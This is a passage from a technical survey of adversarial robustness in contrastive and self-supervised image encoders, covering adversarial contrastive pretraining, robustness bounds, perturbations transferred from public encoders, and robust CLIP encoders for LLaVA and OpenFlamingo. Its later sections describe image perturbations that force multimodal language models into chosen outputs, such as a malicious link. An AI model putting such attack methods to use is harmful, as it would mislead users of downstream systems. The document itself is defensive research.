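The 2025 results raise one difficulty for the argument from negatives. All three versions of MoCo use the InfoNCE loss with negatives, some of which must share the anchor's class, yet their average losses were 71%, 52% and 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the first improvement mainly to a nonlinear projection head and the second to an extra prediction head and larger batches. These explanations are tentative because the versions differ in several ways, but same-class negatives alone can't explain this range.

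### What carries over to new tasks

Çağatan and colleagues then transferred the eight ResNet-50s to nine smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of aircraft and food images. With linear probes, the rank correlation between the losses on ImageNet and those on the new tasks was 0.93 over all attacks combined. MoCoV3 again lost the least, 51% on average, while the supervised network and SwAV lost 60%.

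Results on individual datasets can differ from this pattern. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder's probe lost less accuracy under FGSM at 0.25/255 than any of the other seven, which is the direction Gupta and colleagues would predict. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder lost the most (35%), while SwAV, whose probe had lost the most, lost the least (17%).

After fine-tuning, the linear correlation with ImageNet for tailored attacks fell sharply, from 0.88 to 0.36, as did the rank correlation given earlier. For universal perturbations, the linear correlation stayed at about 0.93. The average loss under tailored attacks also fell, from 60% to 49%. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Nern and colleagues' encoder from CIFAR-100, but that encoder was adversarially trained and so had robustness that fine-tuning could reduce.

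The ImageNet ranking did not carry over to image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. With frozen encoders, all eight networks lost between 73% and 78% of their score on the Pascal VOC dataset.

### How clean and attacked features diverge by layer

Accuracy depends on both the margin and the encoder's sensitivity, so examining the features directly is a better test of smoothness. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compares the features of clean and attacked images layer by layer in ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with contrastive, supervised contrastive or ordinary supervised learning.

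Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of features for the same images. It is high if images that are similar in one set are also similar in the other, and it equals 1 if the sets differ only by a shift, rotation or change of scale. In networks without adversarial training, CKA between clean and attacked features was lowest near the end of the network with all three training methods. Contrastive training had therefore not prevented the attack's effect from growing with depth.

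CKA can't be converted into a Lipschitz constant. If an attack moved every feature vector by the same large amount in the same direction, CKA would still be 1, though many predictions might change. A low value therefore shows that the attack rearranged the images' features relative to one another, but not how far it moved them.

Ghofrani and colleagues also attacked the encoder without using the classifier, by raising the contrastive loss with 40-step PGD at 4/255. The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.3% to 19.6% for contrastive training and from 93.6% to 30.3% for supervised contrastive training. They attribute the difference to contrastive training's use of same-class images as negatives. But they trained all networks for only 200 epochs, and 84.3% is well below the 92.7% that Gupta and colleagues reached with 1,000 epochs, so some of the gap may come from stopping contrastive training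 too early.

### Does tighter class geometry cause robustness?

If weak separation makes contrastive features vulnerable, then clustering each class's features more tightly should improve robustness even when nothing else changes. Çağatan and colleagues found that distances within and between classes did not explain robustness on CIFAR-10, which is evidence against this, though it is only correlational and covers eight encoders. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) comes closer to an experimental test, using supervised networks.

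CCAR divides the features into equal blocks, one per class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each block has five features. Training adds a penalty equal to the average squared value of the features outside the correct class's block. This pushes different classes into perpendicular directions and reduces the spread of each class outside its own block.

The penalty changed the geometry as intended. On CIFAR-100, the Fisher ratio (the scatter between classes divided by the scatter within them) was 2.44, compared with 0.77 for ordinary cross-entropy training. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CCAR also produced more compact classes. It was more accurate than the baseline under random noise and single-step FGSM, but about as vulnerable under 20-step PGD.

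Samanta and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for changes to the features. If a feature vector h of class y lies entirely in its own block, no feature change shorter than w_y·h/‖w_y − w_k‖ can switch the prediction to class k, where w_y and w_k are the classifier's weight vectors. This is the margin from Nern and colleagues' Theorem 2 in the special case where class k's score is zero before the change. The guarantee does not extend to changes to the image, because the penalty does not limit how far a small pixel change can move h.

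We would expect the PGD result if the margins grew but an iterative attack could still move the features far enough to cross them. The gain under FGSM doesn't contradict this, because a single step can fail on a curved loss surface where repeated smaller steps would succeed. Samanta and colleagues suggest that their method doesn't change the local curvature in a way that resists iterative attacks.

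## Contrastive pretraining on adversarial inputs

Ordinary contrastive training aligns an image with its crops and recoloured copies, but not with the perturbed copies that an attacker would make. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) introduced RoCL, and *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced ACL. Both methods add such perturbed copies to the training. Supervised adversarial training perturbs an image to raise the classification loss, which requires a label. RoCL and ACL perturb it to raise the contrastive loss instead, so they need no labels. Zou and Liu's risk bound later gave this approach a theoretical justification.

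### The algorithm

RoCL processes each batch as follows:

1. Draw two random views, v and w, of every image.
2. Run PGD within the perturbation ball around v to raise the contrastive loss, with w as the positive and views of other images as negatives. The end point is the attacked view v'.
3. Compute the contrastive loss for v with both w and v' as positives. Add a second contrastive loss with v' as the anchor and w as its positive.
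4. Update the encoder and the projection head to lower the total.

The second loss in step 3 matters because the first one adds the two positives inside the logarithm, and so can be small when w matches v but not v'.

The attack is designed to make the encoder mistake an image for another one in the batch. Kim and colleagues also tried simpler attacks that ignore the other images. Training against an attack that only lowered cosine similarity gave a robust accuracy of 9.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.3% for the contrastive attack. But training against an attack based on mean squared distance gave 40.1%, so an attack can be useful without using the other images.

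### What this does to the bounds

Let a_ε be the largest feature distance between any two points in the perturbation balls around the views of one image. The ordinary alignment error a compares only the views themselves. Since the image counts as one of its own views, an attack can move its features by at most a_ε, whatever the value of L. The measured alignment error a_ε can therefore replace Lε as the bound on this movement.

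Perturbation balls also help to connect different images of a class. Suppose the closest views of two images are δ apart in ℓ2, and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of ε. Each ball reaches a distance ε into the gap, so the Lipschitz constant only has to cover what is left. For any attacked version x' of the first image and any view u of the second,

‖f(x') − f(u)‖ ≤ 2a_ε + L · max(0, δ − 2ε).

In the earlier example, δ = 0.5 and ε = 1.74, so the balls overlap and this bound does not depend on L. If a_ε = 0.1, the attacked features lie within 0.2 of the other image's features. The Lipschitz bound gave 0.27 for L = 0.1 and would give 1.17 for L = 0.5.

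However, measuring a_ε with PGD gives only a lower bound. Training also acts on the output of the projection head, so the features f(x) may still move in directions that don't affect that output.

Even an exact a_ε would cover only the training images, whereas a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere would also cover new ones. A large network can be flat around 50,000 training images and steep around a new one. Yang and colleagues' supervised networks, for example, were far more robust on training images than on others.

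The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the training radius. Kim and colleagues trained RoCL at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and their linear probe's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% at that radius to 9.6% at 16/255. RoCL did better than supervised adversarial training against norms not used in training, with 63.8% accuracy compared with 59.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. But that ℓ2 attack may have been weak, since an ordinary supervised network that scored zero under the ℓ∞ attack scored 13% under the ℓ2 one.

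### Which views to attack

Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of ACL. The first perturbs one view of each pair, and the second perturbs both. The third, dual stream, adds the loss on a clean pair to the loss on a pair with both views perturbed. They then fine-tuned each encoder with supervised adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was 52.8% with dual stream, 52.1% with one perturbed view and 50.1% with only the perturbed pair, compared with 50.0% for ordinary SimCLR pretraining and 49.4% for no pretraining. Perturbing both views without a clean pair also reduced clean accuracy to 78.7%, compared with 79.9% without pretraining.

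ACL keeps two sets of batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale the features inside the network, because clean and attacked images have different feature statistics. With the set for attacked images, a linear probe scored 79.8% on clean images and 30.3% under PGD. With the set for clean images, it scored 91.0% and 0.2%. ACL in effect produces two encoders that share convolutional weights, and a robustness bound for one doesn't apply to the other.

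Training the probe on attacked images raised the 30.3% to 44.2%, which means much of ACL's robustness depended on further adversarial training with labels. Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL to stay robust under a probe trained only on clean images. AdvCL perturbs the whole photograph instead of a random crop, because attackers do the same at test time. It also adds a view that contains only the high-frequency part of the image (edges and fine detail), where attacks tend to concentrate. Finally, it clusters the training images using features from another pretrained network, and trains the encoder adversarially to predict each image's cluster as a pseudo-label.

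Perturbing the whole image made the largest difference to AdvCL's accuracy under PGD, which was 50.2%, compared with 43.5% for the best version that perturbed augmented views. The high-frequency view added only 0.3 points. Without the pseudo-labels, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.9%. These labels came from clusters supplied by a network trained on ImageNet without labels, so AdvCL used more images than RoCL or ACL, though clusters from a CIFAR-10 encoder worked almost as well (50.1%).

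### A penalty with its own downstream bound

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, directly penalise the effect of an attack on the features. An encoder could easily lower a penalty on the distance ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ by shrinking all its features, without making any prediction safer.

Their encoder avoids this by producing a normal distribution for each image, with a mean and a variance for every feature, and drawing the features at random from it. The penalty is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the distribution for the clean image and that for any attacked version. Shrinking the means and the noise together leaves it unchanged. If the downstream loss always lies between 0 and M, then

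adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + (M/√2) · √(average of the largest KL divergence).

This is because changing the distribution of the features changes the average loss by at most M times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2). The penalty uses no labels, so the bound applies to any classification task on the same distribution of images. The penalty also compares distributions image by image, so it penalizes an attack that swaps two classes, whereas the overall divergence that Tran and colleagues use may not.

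If the noise has the same standard deviation s in every direction, an attack that moves the mean by t produces a KL divergence of t²/(2s²), and the extra term becomes Mt/(2s). With M = 3, keeping this term below 0.1 requires t < 0.067s. This means s must be at least about 15 times the largest shift an attack can cause, and the classes must still be distinguishable through that noise. The measured penalty doesn't certify the bound, because PGD only estimates the largest divergence.

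### The first results on CIFAR-10

All results below are for 18-layer ResNets at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The third column lists the training that followed pretraining. A "clean probe" is a linear probe trained on clean images, an "attacked probe" is one trained on attacked images, and "full" means adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network with labels.

| Pretraining | Who tested it | Evaluation | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
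|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | Kim and colleagues | Clean probe | 83.7% | 40.3% | – |
| RoCL | Kim and colleagues | Attacked probe | 80.4% | 47.7% | – |
| RoCL | Fan and colleagues | Clean probe | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| ACL | Jiang and colleagues | Clean probe | 79.8% | 30.3% | – |
| ACL | Fan and colleagues | Clean probe | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| ACL | Jiang and colleagues | Full | 82.2% | 52.8% | – |
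| AdvCL | Fan and colleagues | Clean probe | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% |
| AdvCL | Fan and colleagues | Full | 83.6% | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty | Nguyen and colleagues | Clean probe | 82.3% | 42.6% | – |
| Supervised adversarial | Fan and colleagues | Clean probe | 79.8% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Supervised adversarial | Fan and colleagues | Full | 79.9% | 49.9% | 46.2% |

Rows that use different evaluations are not comparable. Full fine-tuning changes every weight using labelled, attacked images, so it tests how well the encoder works as a starting point for training, not how robust its existing features are. Even the same evaluation can give very different results. ACL's clean probe scored 30.3% in the original paper and 42.9% in Fan and colleagues' test.

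PGD also overestimates the robustness of some methods more than others. RoCL loses 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while supervised adversarial training loses only 2. With a clean probe, AdvCL leads the supervised encoder by 6 points under PGD but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

### Faster training, and two unreliable sets of results

Adversarial contrastive pretraining is slow, partly because contrastive methods need many epochs. Ghofrani and Jamshidi tried to speed it up with EMP-SSL, a method that takes many crops of each image and pulls the crops' features towards their average. EMP-SSL uses no negative pairs and prevents collapse by rewarding features that spread out over many directions. With 16 crops per image, 30 epochs of EMP-SSL took 530 minutes, while 500 epochs of adversarial SimCLR took 934.

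They then added free adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. This cut training time to 97 minutes. With probes trained on attacked images, the faster version scored 75.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 33.3% under PGD at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial EMP-SSL scored 76.6% and 28.5%, and adversarial SimCLR scored 72.9% and 16.8%.

The time savings are convincing because all the methods ran on the same hardware. The claim that the new method beats supervised training is weaker, since the two supervised baselines scored only 16.3% and 23.8% at 8/255, far below the supervised baselines in the table above. The AutoAttack results also show one EMP-SSL model scoring 23.9% at 4/255 but 26.6% at 8/255, which is impossible because every perturbation allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one.

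*C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025) aligns each image with two attacked copies, one made by PGD and the other by the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack. Ghosh and colleagues report 68.7% accuracy under PGD for a 50-layer ResNet at a radius of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. But the same network scored only 55.3% under single-step FGSM, so PGD missed many adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy is at most 55.3%. The 18-layer version scored 25.8% under FGSM, well below RoCL's accuracy under PGD. Ghosh and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

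### Attacks guided by clusters

An attack on the contrastive loss depends on which images share a batch. If the attack pushes an image of a cat towards another image of a cat, the perturbed image may still be easy to classify correctly, and the encoder learns little from it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2026) choose the target more carefully in *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*.

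They first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder for 1,000 epochs. In a second stage of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, they cluster the images by their features, and the attack moves each image away from its own cluster centre and towards that of a distant cluster. They set the number of clusters with an automatic criterion, which gave 60 to 90, so the method can be used without knowing that there are ten classes.

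The next table gives CIFAR-10 results reported by Seo and colleagues for 18-layer ResNets with clean probes, along with training times on a single graphics card. DeACL also starts from an ordinary contrastive encoder, then trains a second, robust encoder to reproduce the first one's features. DynACL-AIR++ is the most robust of three versions of a method that changes the strength of augmentation during training.

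| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 86 |
| DeACL | 80.2% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 9 |
| DynACL-AIR++ | 81.9% | 49.0% | 47.1% | 73 |
| Cluster-guided | 83.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 13 |

The cluster-guided method is barely ahead of DeACL under PGD but nearly 5 points ahead under AutoAttack. Its accuracy depends heavily on the architecture. Under AutoAttack, it reached 51.9% with a 34-layer ResNet but only 35.7% with a small vision transformer.

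### The distance from supervised adversarial training

These are the best label-free results here with a credible AutoAttack evaluation. On an 18-layer ResNet, the label-free method no longer trails Fan and colleagues' supervised baseline. Its 50.1% is 7.9 points above the supervised encoder with a clean probe and 3.9 points above the same encoder fully fine-tuned.

But the baseline dates from 2021 and uses a small network. When Jiang and colleagues moved supervised adversarial training to a wider, 34-layer network, accuracy under PGD rose from 49.4% to 55.5%. The lead over the small baseline therefore doesn't show that label-free training has overtaken the best supervised methods. A fair comparison would use the same large network, images and attack for both approaches.

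Label-free pretraining has a clearer advantage when labels are scarce. With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, Nguyen and colleagues reached 37.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 15.9% for the better of two supervised adversarial methods. Jiang and colleagues used ACL to initialise a method that guesses labels for the unlabelled images and trains on these along with the labelled ones. With 1% of the labels, this raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 50.7%.

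Supervised adversarial training can also fit one task too closely. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares supervised and label-free adversarial training for networks that turn images into discrete codes. Supervised training gave the best accuracy and robustness on its own task but severely reduced clean accuracy on two other tasks. Label-free training improved robustness on other datasets as well.

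### Why a classifier trained on clean images can be robust

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model to explain how a downstream classifier can inherit robustness without being trained on attacked inputs. Each input has d underlying features, of which only about k are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. The network receives a rotated copy of these features with a little noise. It has one hidden layer, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of some features and outputs the sum only if its magnitude exceeds a threshold.

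Suppose a neuron responds to features 1 and 2, and only feature 1 is active. Feature 1 switches the neuron on, so the attacker can also alter the output by changing feature 2. If the neuron responds only to feature 1, changing feature 2 doesn't alter the output, because feature 2 has its own neurons and the attack is too small to switch them on.

Neurons that mix features and neurons that don't can minimise the clean loss equally well, so clean training doesn't favour either kind. The adversarial loss, however, differs between them. In the supervised case, an attack raises the loss by order ε√k if each neuron responds to a single feature, but by up to order ε√(mk) if neurons respond to as many as m features. With m = 10, the second increase is about three times the first, ignoring constants. Xing and colleagues call the move towards single-feature neurons purification.

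In the contrastive case, the pressure to purify comes from negative pairs. The model scores a pair by multiplying the features of its two inputs. Both inputs in a positive pair have the same active features, so if an attacker raises an inactive feature in one input, the change is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the score. In a negative pair, that feature may be active in the other input, in which case the score changes. In simulations with d = 1,000 and k = 10, the adversarial loss on negative pairs rose as neurons mixed more features, while the loss on positive pairs hardly changed. This mechanism can't explain robustness in methods without negatives, such as EMP-SSL.

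If every neuron responds to at most one feature, a downstream classifier trained only on clean data loses no more than order ε√k under attack. The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The downstream data must have the same kind of sparse features under the same rotation, though the labels may differ.
- The attack must be too small to switch neurons on or off.
- The encoder must minimise the adversarial loss. The analysis fixes the output layer by a formula and doesn't follow the training process.

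The downstream result depends on complete purification, which real training may not achieve. The matching result for clean pretraining shows only that some encoders with the lowest clean loss are much more vulnerable, not that training will find one of them.

Experiments with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 agree with the main prediction. A final layer trained on clean images reached 39.3% accuracy under PGD attack on a RoCL encoder and 0.1% on an ordinary one. Training the final layer on attacked images raised the ordinary encoder's accuracy under attack only to 10.9%, and its clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 47.7%, so training the final layer alone can't make a fragile encoder robust. In adversarially trained networks, each first-layer filter also contained fewer colours, which looks like purification but doesn't establish that purification caused the robustness.

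### What the robustness costs

Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass through the network, so an update with a five-step attack takes roughly six times as much compute. For supervised training of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues cite 1 hour for clean training and 20 hours for adversarial training. Seo and colleagues save time by running the attack only in the shorter second stage. Of their 13 hours, ordinary contrastive training took 7.4 and adversarial training took 4.4.

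Clean accuracy also drops, from 91.3% with SimCLR to 83.7% with RoCL in Kim and colleagues' tests. The cluster-guided method, which came six years later, does no better, at 83.2%.

Strong augmentation, which contrastive learning depends on, can make adversarial training less effective. Kim and colleagues applied RoCL's augmentations to TRADES, a supervised method that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs. Its clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.3%, and its accuracy under PGD attack fell from 48.0% to 42.7%.

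One possible reason follows from an argument by Nguyen and colleagues. If the perturbation balls of two inputs from different classes overlap, training that flattens the features within each ball pulls the two classes together. Whole CIFAR-10 photographs are too far apart for their balls to overlap at 8/255, but small crops of a dog photograph and a ship photograph may be close enough if both show little except water.

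Several methods therefore combine attacks with weaker augmentations. AdvCL perturbs the whole photograph. Seo and colleagues use strong augmentation in the clean first stage, but only slight shifts and horizontal flips in the adversarial second stage. Weaker augmentation can reduce clean accuracy, as it did when Ghofrani and Jamshidi used larger patches in adversarial SimCLR, although robustness improved.

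## What downstream models inherit from a shared encoder

Models that reuse an encoder can inherit its weaknesses in two ways. First, a downstream model may be about as sensitive to small input changes as the encoder itself. Nern and colleagues bounded this sensitivity for linear probes. Attackers normally exploit it using the complete model. Second, a perturbation computed on the encoder alone may also fool the models built on it, so anyone who can download a public encoder could attack classifiers they have never seen.

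### Why an attack on the encoder can reach the classifier

Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x', whose features f(x') lie within a distance η of f(w), the features of an image w from another class. If η were zero, every classifier that receives only the features would give x' and w the same label. For a linear classifier, the margin condition of Nern and colleagues guarantees the same label as long as η is smaller than the distance from f(w) to the nearest decision boundary. With η = 0.1 and a boundary 0.2 away, a linear classifier that has to distinguish the two classes and labels w correctly will mislabel x'. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier's weights or its list of classes. A more complicated classifier can have boundaries that pass closer to f(w), so the same gap may be too large to guarantee that the labels match.

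The feature change also has to be large. If f(x) and f(w) are 1 apart, the attack must move the features by at least 0.9, which is impossible if Lε is below 0.9. A smaller change would have to point towards a decision boundary, and an attacker who doesn't know the classifier can't choose that direction. In 512 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 4% of its length along the line to any given boundary.

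Fine-tuning replaces f with a new encoder g. If it moves the features of x' and w by at most c each, then

‖g(x') − g(w)‖ ≤ η + 2c.

With η = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the gap is at most 0.18, so the old perturbation still works against a boundary 0.2 away. With c = 0.1, the gap could be 0.3, and the perturbation may no longer work.

### Perturbations that survive fine-tuning

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They trained 18-layer ResNets on a new task in one of three ways: from scratch, by training a new classifier on a frozen ImageNet encoder, or by fine-tuning that whole encoder. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under 10-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 (presumably in brightness steps).

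| New task | From scratch | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% / 40.2% | 86.5% / 3.4% | 89.8% / 15.7% |
| Cars | 74.5% / 53.6% | 41.9% / 0.1% | 81.3% / 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 57.3% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 95.5% / 1.3% |

PGD overstated the robustness of the networks trained from scratch. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, their accuracy was 5.6% on Pets and 18.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0% and 0.4% for the fine-tuned networks. The fine-tuned network did better on a set of flower photographs, with 11.4% compared with 3.5% from scratch. Pretraining still made the network less robust on six of the seven datasets, but often by much less than under PGD.

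In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether perturbations carry over by computing universal perturbations using only the pretrained network. These clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but barely affected the ones trained from scratch. In another test, a universal perturbation computed on a network after fine-tuning also worked on it at the start of fine-tuning, which suggests that the weakness came from pretraining.

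These encoders were trained with labels. Çağatan and colleagues found a similar pattern in self-supervised encoders, where a downstream model's vulnerability to universal perturbations correlated with the original encoder's, even after fine-tuning.

### A defence against perturbations made on public encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, study an attacker who has a public encoder but doesn't know the downstream task. The attacker wants perturbations that fool any classifier built on the encoder, even after fine-tuning. The defender can't influence pretraining but can freely modify the downloaded encoder.

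The experiments covered 18-layer ResNets from eleven pretraining methods on six image datasets, with perturbations of up to 10/255. When CIFAR-10 was used for both pretraining and classification, the main attack cut average accuracy from 93.3% to 22.4%. The damage varied widely between encoders. The classifier on SimCLR's encoder kept 47.1% accuracy and the one on BYOL's kept 12.5%, although BYOL was the more robust of the two in Gupta and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

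The ZePAD defence combines three encoders. Two are public encoders from different pretraining methods, which the defender fine-tunes adversarially. The third is a new encoder that the defender trains on clean local images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and more confident predictions get more weight. A prediction with a confidence of 0.9 gets about six times the weight of one with a confidence of 0.5.

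ZePAD raised average accuracy under attack from 22.4% to 78.3% in the CIFAR-10 setting. Its largest average gain was on SVHN, from 13.1% to 87.0%. The "zero sacrifice" in the title is only roughly true. In the CIFAR-10 setting, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average but fell for four of the eleven encoders, by up to 3.8 points. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, probably because ZePAD trains its encoders on the new task's own images.

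These figures measure resistance to perturbations made on public encoders, which is an easier test than measuring accuracy against an attacker who has the whole system. Even in the test that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders but not the local one. An attacker with all three encoders could search for a perturbation that fools their combined vote. Part of the gain comes from using several encoders. In one test, combining them raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4% without adversarial fine-tuning, and to 74.7% with it.

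### Making CLIP robust by fine-tuning

CLIP is the most important case because so many systems reuse it. The ordinary model has almost no robustness for them to inherit. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 76.6% on clean images and 0% under adversarial perturbations with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder adversarially with class labels. It pulls the features of an attacked image towards the text embedding of the correct class and away from those of the other classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) gives the original settings as a radius of 1/255 and two PGD steps. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that TeCoA averaged about 27% accuracy over 16 datasets under AutoAttack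 at the same radius.

The method of Schlarmann and colleagues, called FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. It keeps the features of an attacked image close to the features that the original encoder f₀ gives the clean image, by minimising

max ‖f(x') − f₀(x)‖²,

where the maximum runs over the perturbation ball around x. Let q be the largest distance in this expression. The ball contains x itself, so fine-tuning has moved the clean features by at most q. By the triangle inequality, an attack can then move the new features by at most 2q. A small q therefore limits both the new encoder's sensitivity and its departure from the original, and the cosine bound extends this to similarities with any text. As with a_ε, PGD only estimates q, and only for the training images.

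Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with both methods for two epochs on ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table gives zero-shot results from Wang, Xie and colleagues, who developed ΔCLIP. The attacks have a radius of 4/255, and the averages cover ImageNet and five related test sets, including sets of sketches and unusual photographs.

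| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Average, clean | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224-pixel images | 75.5% | – | 72.1% | – |
| CLIP, 336-pixel images | 76.6% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1% | 35.7% | 61.5% | 23.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 17.4% | 63.5% | 13.7% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 27.6% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.3% | 23.8% |
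| ΔCLIP, 336-pixel images | 74.8% | 60.0% | 68.4% | 52.1% |

Testing only on ImageNet misses most of the clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning. At 4/255, TeCoA lost less than a point of clean accuracy on ImageNet but about 18 points on average over the six sets, compared with about 16 for FARE. TeCoA kept more accuracy under attack, but these test sets favour it because they share all or many of their classes with ImageNet, whose class texts TeCoA trains on.

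*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the methods on a smaller CLIP model after fine-tuning on captioned web images instead of ImageNet. FARE again kept more clean accuracy than TeCoA on nearly every dataset.

### Language models that reuse the image encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are language models that receive images through CLIP's frozen image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced this encoder with the robust ones without retraining anything else. The table shows LLaVA's average score over two image-captioning and two question-answering tasks.

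| Image encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Much of the robustness carried over to the language model, but even with the best encoder, the model kept only 40% of its clean score under attacks of radius 4/255. OpenFlamingo behaved similarly. At that radius, its score fell from 53.0 to 0.4 with ordinary CLIP and from 47.5 to 14.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted attacks that try to force a particular output, such as a link to a malicious website.

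FARE may do better than TeCoA on clean images because it directly penalises changes in the length of an image's features. TeCoA's loss depends only on cosine similarity, so training could double that length without changing the loss. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the features without normalising them, so their language models would then receive inputs unlike those they learned from.

### Adversarial pretraining from the start

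Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ΔCLIP adversarially from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing encoder. The attack perturbs each image to match the wrong captions in its batch, and training pulls the perturbed image's features towards its own caption. They trained the text encoder on clean data beforehand and kept it frozen. Adversarial training often takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as standard training, so they began with small images and two PGD steps, and increased both in later stages.

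ΔCLIP scores 60.0% on attacked ImageNet images, 17.5 points above the best fine-tuned encoder in the table. Adversarial pretraining may not account for the whole gap, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on a different web collection with partly synthetic captions.

The paper describes the loss of clean performance as little to none. ΔCLIP scored an average of 6 points lower than CLIP at the same image size across the six sets. Most of the gap came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, where ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and CLIP scored 77.5%. An ordinary CLIP-style model trained on another web collection scored 46.5% there, so the training data may explain much of the difference.

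The robustness carried over to LLaVA here too. Wang, Xie and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on images perturbed to make it predict the wrong next word. They report that the two defences together improved robustness by about 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering over earlier methods. When they tried the second defence on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, training failed completely. A fragile encoder may therefore be hard to compensate for later in the system.

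### The text encoder

None of these methods includes attacks on the text. In zero-shot image classification, the user usually writes the class texts, so an attacker may have no access to them. But in image search, content filtering and image generation, CLIP receives text written by other people.

The margin argument shows how text edits add to an image attack. Suppose the attack moves the normalised image features by v, and text edits move the embeddings t_y and t_j by at most e each. The lead of class y over class j then falls by at most

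‖v‖ · ‖t_y − t_j‖ + 2e.

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.05 and the text embeddings were 0.63 apart. An attack that moves the image features by 0.04 can halve that lead, so the answer is safe only if each text embedding moves by less than about 0.0125.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's idea to text. Its method, LEAF, keeps the embedding of an edited text close to the original encoder's embedding of the unedited text. The paper tested ImageNet classification under image perturbations of up to 2/255, and news topic classification against an attacker who could change one character.

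| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making the image or text encoder robust did not improve robustness to attacks on the other encoder's input. Because LEAF and FARE each keep their encoder close to the original, users can train the two separately and combine them, though this lowers clean ImageNet accuracy by about 4 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change images and texts together.

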